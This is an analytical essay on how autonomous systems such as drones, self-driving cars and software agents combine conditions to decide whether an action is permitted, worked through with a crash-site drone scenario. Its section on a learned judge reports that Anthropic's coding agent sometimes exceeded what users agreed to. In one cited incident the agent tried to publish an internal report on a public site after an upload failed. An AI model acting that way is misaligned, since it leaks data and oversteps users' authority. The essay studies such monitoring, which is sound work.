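An emergency can widen or narrow a permission, depending largely on who wants to act. During a fire, a fire engine may pass a red light, but robotaxis must stay out of the street. A rule therefore has to specify who is responding as well as whether there is an emergency, and the responder's identity can be harder to verify than the fire. Software agents have no special rule for emergencies, which is probably wise because an attacker can type "this is an emergency" as easily as a user can.

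Engineers can calculate how long a sensor reading stays valid, but somebody has to choose when an approval expires. A robot arm may need readings less than a tenth of a second old, while a Norwegian drone authorisation lasts two years, over 600 million times as long. A single age limit for a whole system would therefore be far too loose for some conditions or far too strict for others.

When a condition is unknown, most of these systems refuse or stop, but the hospital opens the record and the pump keeps dosing. One calculation can justify both. Let p be the probability that the action is inadmissible, H the harm of wrongly allowing it, and C the harm of wrongly refusing it. Allowing the action does less expected harm if p × H < (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

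p < C / (C + H)

If a wrong flight is 99 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, a drone should fly only when p is below 1 per cent. If shutting out an unconscious man's doctor is 99 times as harmful as letting a curious colleague read his record, the software should open the record unless p exceeds 99 per cent. Both ratios are invented. The formula assumes the only choices are to allow or refuse, but the pump's background dose shows that a third option may be better than either.

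The systems also enforce their rules at different times. Qin and colleagues cite a distinction by Grossi and others between regimentation, which prevents a forbidden action, and sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards. A robot arm's controller blocks a forbidden movement, while a hospital lets a doctor read a patient's record and may discipline her later. Penalties work only where people can tolerate a first offence and the offender has something to lose, so they suit doctors better than software agents.

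### A drone at a crash site

Most of these systems have to combine several conditions into one answer, and the method of combining them can decide the result. Suppose a lorry has overturned on a country road, and a television company wants to fly a drone over the wreck. Its software scores four conditions from 0 to 1:

- The company has a valid permission for the airspace zone: 1.
- The map of where people are is overdue for an update: 0.3.
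- The estimated risk is low: 0.8.
- The fire service has closed the area: 0.

With equal weights, the overall score is

(1 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0) / 4 = 0.525

If the threshold is 0.5, the drone may fly because the zone permission and the low risk offset the closure, even though neither gives the company a right to ignore it.

A threshold above 0.75 would prevent this, because three perfect scores and a zero average 0.75. But with a threshold of 0.8, a flight with three perfect scores and the overdue map would still pass with 0.825, while a flight that scored 0.79 on every condition would fail. The map also affects the score twice, because the software used it to estimate the risk.

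### Requiring everything, and ranking exceptions

The strictest alternative is to require every condition to hold. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for software agents in companies. Each action must meet ten requirements, including a valid identity, a permitted tool, enough budget and a complete audit record, and it fails if it misses any of them. Under this rule, the closure alone would ground the television company's drone. The best argument for this model is that nobody can trade one authority's condition against another's, and an auditor can always name the condition that failed.

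A system that requires every condition to hold typically fails by refusing too much. If each of ten conditions is wrongly judged false for 1 per cent of proper actions, and these errors are independent, the system refuses nearly 10 per cent of proper actions. It would also ground the fire service's own drone at an emergency, where that drone is probably the one aircraft that should be flying.

Ranked exceptions solve that second problem. As with the defeasible rules for crossing a solid line, a higher-ranked rule for fire-service aircraft can override the closure while the television drone stays grounded. This is close to how lawmakers write rules, and adding an exception doesn't require rewriting the old ones.

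But somebody has to rank every pair of rules that can conflict. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and a missing priority may go unnoticed until both rules apply at once. An exception can also override more than intended. If "fire-service aircraft may fly here" overrides every prohibition, it also overrides the ban on flying low over people.

### A risk ceiling behind hard rules

Tripathi and colleagues go on to add a limit on risk. They define the admissible actions as

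{ a : Feasible(a) = 1 and Risk(a) ≤ ρ_max(p) }

Feasible(a) is 1 if the action a satisfies all the hard rules. The ceiling ρ_max is the highest acceptable risk, and it depends on p, here a security profile that ranges from low to very high. A low risk can't offset a broken rule, so the drone's 0.8 makes no difference while the area is closed. The ceiling covers dangers that the rules leave out, such as a gusty wind near a damaged power line, which is the model's main advantage over a list of rules. The agent can still choose the most useful of the admissible actions.

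The model fails when its picture of the situation is wrong. Tripathi and colleagues give a bound on the errors:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(context wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given that the context is right)

Suppose the recorded context is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, and the checker wrongly allows an unsafe action in 0.1 per cent of cases where the context is right. A perfect checker would lower the upper bound on the share of cases in which an unsafe action is allowed only from 4.1 to 4 per cent, so the money would be better spent on fresher maps. In the team's own evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8 per cent of the events that violated its policy, and the agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks.

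A ceiling on each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk either. If each flight is allowed up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, 10,000 flights could injure one person on average.

### Breaking the least important rule first

Hard rules don't help much when every option breaks one of them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method for such situations, used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it, so speeding for ten seconds counts as worse than speeding for one. The rules also have an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

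In one of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle and must either hit it or cross a double solid line. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above staying in lane, so the car crosses the line. Similarly, a drone with a failing battery might have to land either on a closed road or among bystanders. The rules forbid both, but under a rulebook that ranks avoiding injuries above obeying closures, the drone lands on the road. The best argument for rulebooks is that they always give an answer, even when every option breaks a rule.

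A planner can also choose between bad options by adding up penalty points, as Tummala and Inclezan's route planner does, but then many small penalties can outweigh a large one. If entering a closed area adds 10 points and each minute of delay adds 1, the drone enters when the detour would take more than ten extra minutes. Under a rulebook that ranks closures above punctuality, it stays out however long the delay. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats weighted scores as the special case in which all rules rank equally. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be merged into a weighted sum, so designers can use weights within a rank and strict priority between ranks.

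Strict priority has a drawback, because the smallest improvement on a high-ranked rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. A route with a 2 in 10 million chance of injury beats one with a 3 in 10 million chance, even if it takes an hour longer. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, therefore gives each rule an acceptable level of risk, γ, and compares only the excess

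e = max(q − γ, 0)

where q is the risk of violating the rule. If γ is 1 in a million, both routes have an excess of zero, and a lower-ranked rule about delay can decide between them. Each rule can also have its own measure of risk. A designer might use the average outcome for passenger comfort, but the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes for collisions.

An emergency can change the priority of the rules in a rulebook. According to *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, making progress may rank above the rules of the road when the vehicle is an ambulance on duty. This change in priority relaxes all of those rules together, whereas an exception relaxes only the rule it names.

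A rulebook's characteristic failure is that it always selects an option, however bad. Censi and colleagues deliberately use no concept of infeasibility, because a moving car has to do something even when all its options are terrible. A rulebook is therefore a poor permission test on its own. If the planner offers two routes over the crash site, the rulebook selects the less bad one, and the drone stays on the ground only if the planner included staying there as an option.

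### A learned judge

A trained model can also judge each action directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that does this for the company's coding agent. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks commands that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

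Such a judge can assess commands that no rule anticipates, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the judge blocked 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The comparison probably overstates the judge's advantage, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also commissioned the study, which tested its own product.

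The judge typically fails by treating something that resembles consent as consent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the judge missed nine (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared code's history. The television company's zone permission could mislead a judge in the same way, because it is a real approval but doesn't cover entry to the closed area.

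### True, false or unknown

An overdue map doesn't make the statement "no crowd is below" 30 per cent true. The statement is either true or false, and the software doesn't know which. Three-valued logic represents this directly, with "unknown" as a third value. In the version introduced by the logician Stephen Kleene, "and" works like this:

| and | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | unknown | false |
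| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | false |
| **false** | false | false | false |

If any condition is false, the result is false, even if other conditions are unknown. The software can therefore refuse the television company's flight without waiting for a new map. If the fire service lifted the closure, the result would depend on the map, because the result is unknown when one condition is unknown and the rest are true. True, false and unknown correspond to Fernandez's answers of allow, refuse and escalate.

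*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also includes a "hold" answer, which a designer could use when facts are merely late. The drone would then wait a minute for the new map and escalate only if the map doesn't arrive.

For the other operators, "not unknown" is still unknown, and "or" is true if either part is true. This can produce an odd result. Suppose a pilot has authorisation to fly in the zone around a chemical works, but her software can't tell whether the zone is active. Two versions of the rule are equivalent in ordinary logic:

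- not active, or (active and authorised)
- not active, or authorised

If "active" is unknown and "authorised" is true, the longer version evaluates to unknown and the shorter one to true. The pilot may fly whether "active" is true or false, so the longer version escalates unnecessarily. Rule writers should test their rules with missing facts as well as true and false ones.

### When new information removes a permission

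In ordinary logic, an extra premise never invalidates a proof. Permissions are different, and Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, illustrate the difference with a one-line program:

`sun :- not clouds`

With no other facts, the rule "the sun is out if there are no clouds" makes "sun" true. Adding the fact "clouds" makes "sun" false. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic. In the same way, a closure message removes a drone's permission to fly, and a later message that exempts the drone restores it.

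The program also shows how missing information can create a permission. In languages of this type, any fact that doesn't follow from the program counts as false, so "no clouds" holds by default even though nobody established that the sky was clear. Under the rule "may fly if not closed", a drone with a broken radio would have permission to enter every closure it hadn't received notice of. The rule should instead require positive evidence, such as a closure list that is less than a minute old and doesn't include this place. If the download fails, the condition becomes unknown.

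Esterhuyse and colleagues designed JustAct for organisations, such as hospitals, that share sensitive data but can't always show each other their policies. An agent has to justify each action with enough policy information to prove that the action is permitted. Later statements and agreements can't refute that it was permitted. Auditors need this guarantee because a hospital that shared an X-ray with the patient's consent did nothing wrong, even if the patient withdraws consent a week later.

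A justification for flying a drone at 14:00 shouldn't be used to keep it in the air at 14:05. The claim that the flight was permitted at 14:00 can remain true after the permission has ended, so the claim has to include the time. Standing authority also has to be distinguished from authorization for a particular action. In an example from the paper on continuous authorization, a trading agent may keep its general permission to place orders of up to $10,000 while its authorization for one order goes out of date.

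### When two authorities disagree

Tripathi and colleagues combine two policies by taking the stricter version of each part. The combined policy allows only the tools that both policies allow, uses the smaller budget, and requires human approval if either policy does. If a drone faced a national height limit of 120 metres and a park limit of 60 metres, the combined limit would be 60 metres. They prove that the result satisfies both policies without adding restrictions that neither requires.

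This works as long as some useful action satisfies both authorities. It fails if the police order every aircraft to leave while air traffic control orders them all to hold their positions. It also leaves little room for exceptions, because each added policy can only tighten the ones already in force. For example, a fire chief could close an area but couldn't exempt her drone from the aviation authority's rules.

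Another approach is to rank the rules by legal force. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) considers how to adapt a car that complies with British rules for the American market. It sorts the two countries' rules into four levels by how binding they are, and uses non-monotonic reasoning to resolve conflicts. A binding requirement can then outrank a recommendation. But this ranking can't resolve conflicts between equally binding rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, so the applicable rule has to depend on the car's location.

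Censi and colleagues suggest an international rulebook to which developers add regional rules. They point out that a new rule is sure to preserve the existing preferences only if it ranks below all the others. A local rule that ranks higher can change how the car chooses between outcomes that have nothing to do with that country, so developers have to recheck the car's behaviour.

Authorities can also conflict without noticing if each permits the use of something they share. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives the example of two factories in different cities on the same river. More than 100 grams of a pollutant a day will kill the fish, and the upstream factory can release up to 60. The downstream city permits its factory to release any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". The downstream factory's limit is 40 grams if it has to ensure that the fish survive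 however much the upstream factory releases, but 100 grams if it only has to leave their survival possible.

For aircraft, the reading that ensures safety seems better. If a valley can safely hold ten drones and one authority may send up to six, the other should permit no more than four. These fixed limits waste space whenever the first authority sends fewer than six, but a shared count would avoid that waste.

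### One model from the parts

A reasonable design can use several of these models for different jobs. Every fact is stored with its source and time. Every condition has a list of accepted sources and an age limit, and its value is unknown if no accepted source has supplied the fact or the fact is too old. A calculated fact is unknown whenever one of its inputs is too old, no matter how recently the software calculated it.

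Exceptions are ranked above particular rules. The drone's permission test could be

zone valid ∧ no crowd below ∧ risk under the ceiling ∧ (no closure ∨ exempt)

The brackets limit the exemption to the closure, so it does not affect the condition about crowds. Only the authority that made a rule, or a higher authority, should be able to create an exception to it.

A learned judge can still be useful in this design if it can only make the answer more cautious. It might change "allow" to "escalate" because a request looks odd, but should never change "refuse" to "allow".

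The system repeats the test when the act takes effect, as commit-time authorization does for software. If the act takes time, the system needs to keep repeating the test and allow a safety margin for changes between tests.

Whenever the answer is not "allow", the system works through a list of fallbacks, each of which must pass its own test. An incident that Anthropic describes shows why. Its coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated judge blocked the attempt. Physical fallbacks need testing too, since a drone can hover only if it has enough charge and no other aircraft needs the space. If every fallback fails, the system should use a rulebook to choose among them, because it can no longer refuse.

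This combination has not been tested as a whole, and it would probably escalate often. If each of five conditions is independently unknown 2 per cent of the time, nearly 10 per cent of otherwise proper requests will have at least one unknown condition. A lost data link could also make the same condition unknown for every drone in the area at once, and their operators would face a queue like the one Waymo's staff faced in San Francisco.

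### The fire service's drone

Suppose the lorry overturned at 13:40, and the fire service wants to fly its own drone over the wreck. At 14:05, the software has these facts:

| Condition | Source | Time of the fact | Valid for | Value at 14:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone permission valid | aviation authority | 14:04 | 1 hour | true |
| No crowd below | map of people | 11:00 | 2 hours | unknown |
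| Risk under the ceiling | calculation from the map | 14:03 | as long as its inputs | unknown |
| No closure | fire service | 14:00 | 1 hour | false |
| Exempt from the closure | fire service's list of aircraft | 14:04 | 10 minutes | true for its own drone, false for the television company's |

For the television company, the test gives

true ∧ unknown ∧ unknown ∧ (false ∨ false) = false

The software refuses, and there is nothing for a supervisor to decide. For the fire service, it gives

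true ∧ unknown ∧ unknown ∧ (false ∨ true) = unknown

The exemption deals with the closure but leaves the doubt about people on the ground. That doubt is serious because the map predates the crash and may show an empty field where passengers and firefighters are now standing. An equal-weight score would hide this problem. If the exemption raised the closure's score from 0 to 1, the total would rise to 0.775, and the drone would fly over the site still using the outdated map.

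The crew can resolve the doubt by taking a picture from the edge of the site. If it shows no crowd in the flight area and the recalculated risk is under the ceiling, the drone may fly. If it shows a crowd, the software blocks the flight. The fire chief may still want to fly over people to look for casualties, but that requires a separate exception from the aviation authority, perhaps with a minimum height. The two services would do better to agree on this exception before any crash than to negotiate it by radio during one.

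If the list of exempt aircraft were 20 minutes old, the exemption would also be unknown, and the bracket would be "false or unknown", which evaluates to unknown. The crew would then have to confirm the drone's status with the officer in charge as well as check the ground.

A result of "true" covers only the conditions written into the test. This test has no condition about other aircraft, so the software could allow the flight while an air ambulance was two minutes away. Tripathi and colleagues likewise note that their proofs hold relative to the written policy and don't establish that the policy is complete. The fire service would need to add a condition that no crewed aircraft is approaching, based on data no more than a few seconds old.

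Suppose it does, and the helicopter appears when the drone is already over the wreck. The next test fails, so the software turns to the fallbacks. Hovering fails because the helicopter needs the airspace, and returning to the take-off point fails because a fire engine has parked there. A field 60 metres away passes, and the drone lands in it. If people had been standing in the field, every fallback would have failed. A rulebook that ranked injuries as the worst outcome, obstructing the rescue second and losing the drone last would have landed the drone in the nearest pond.
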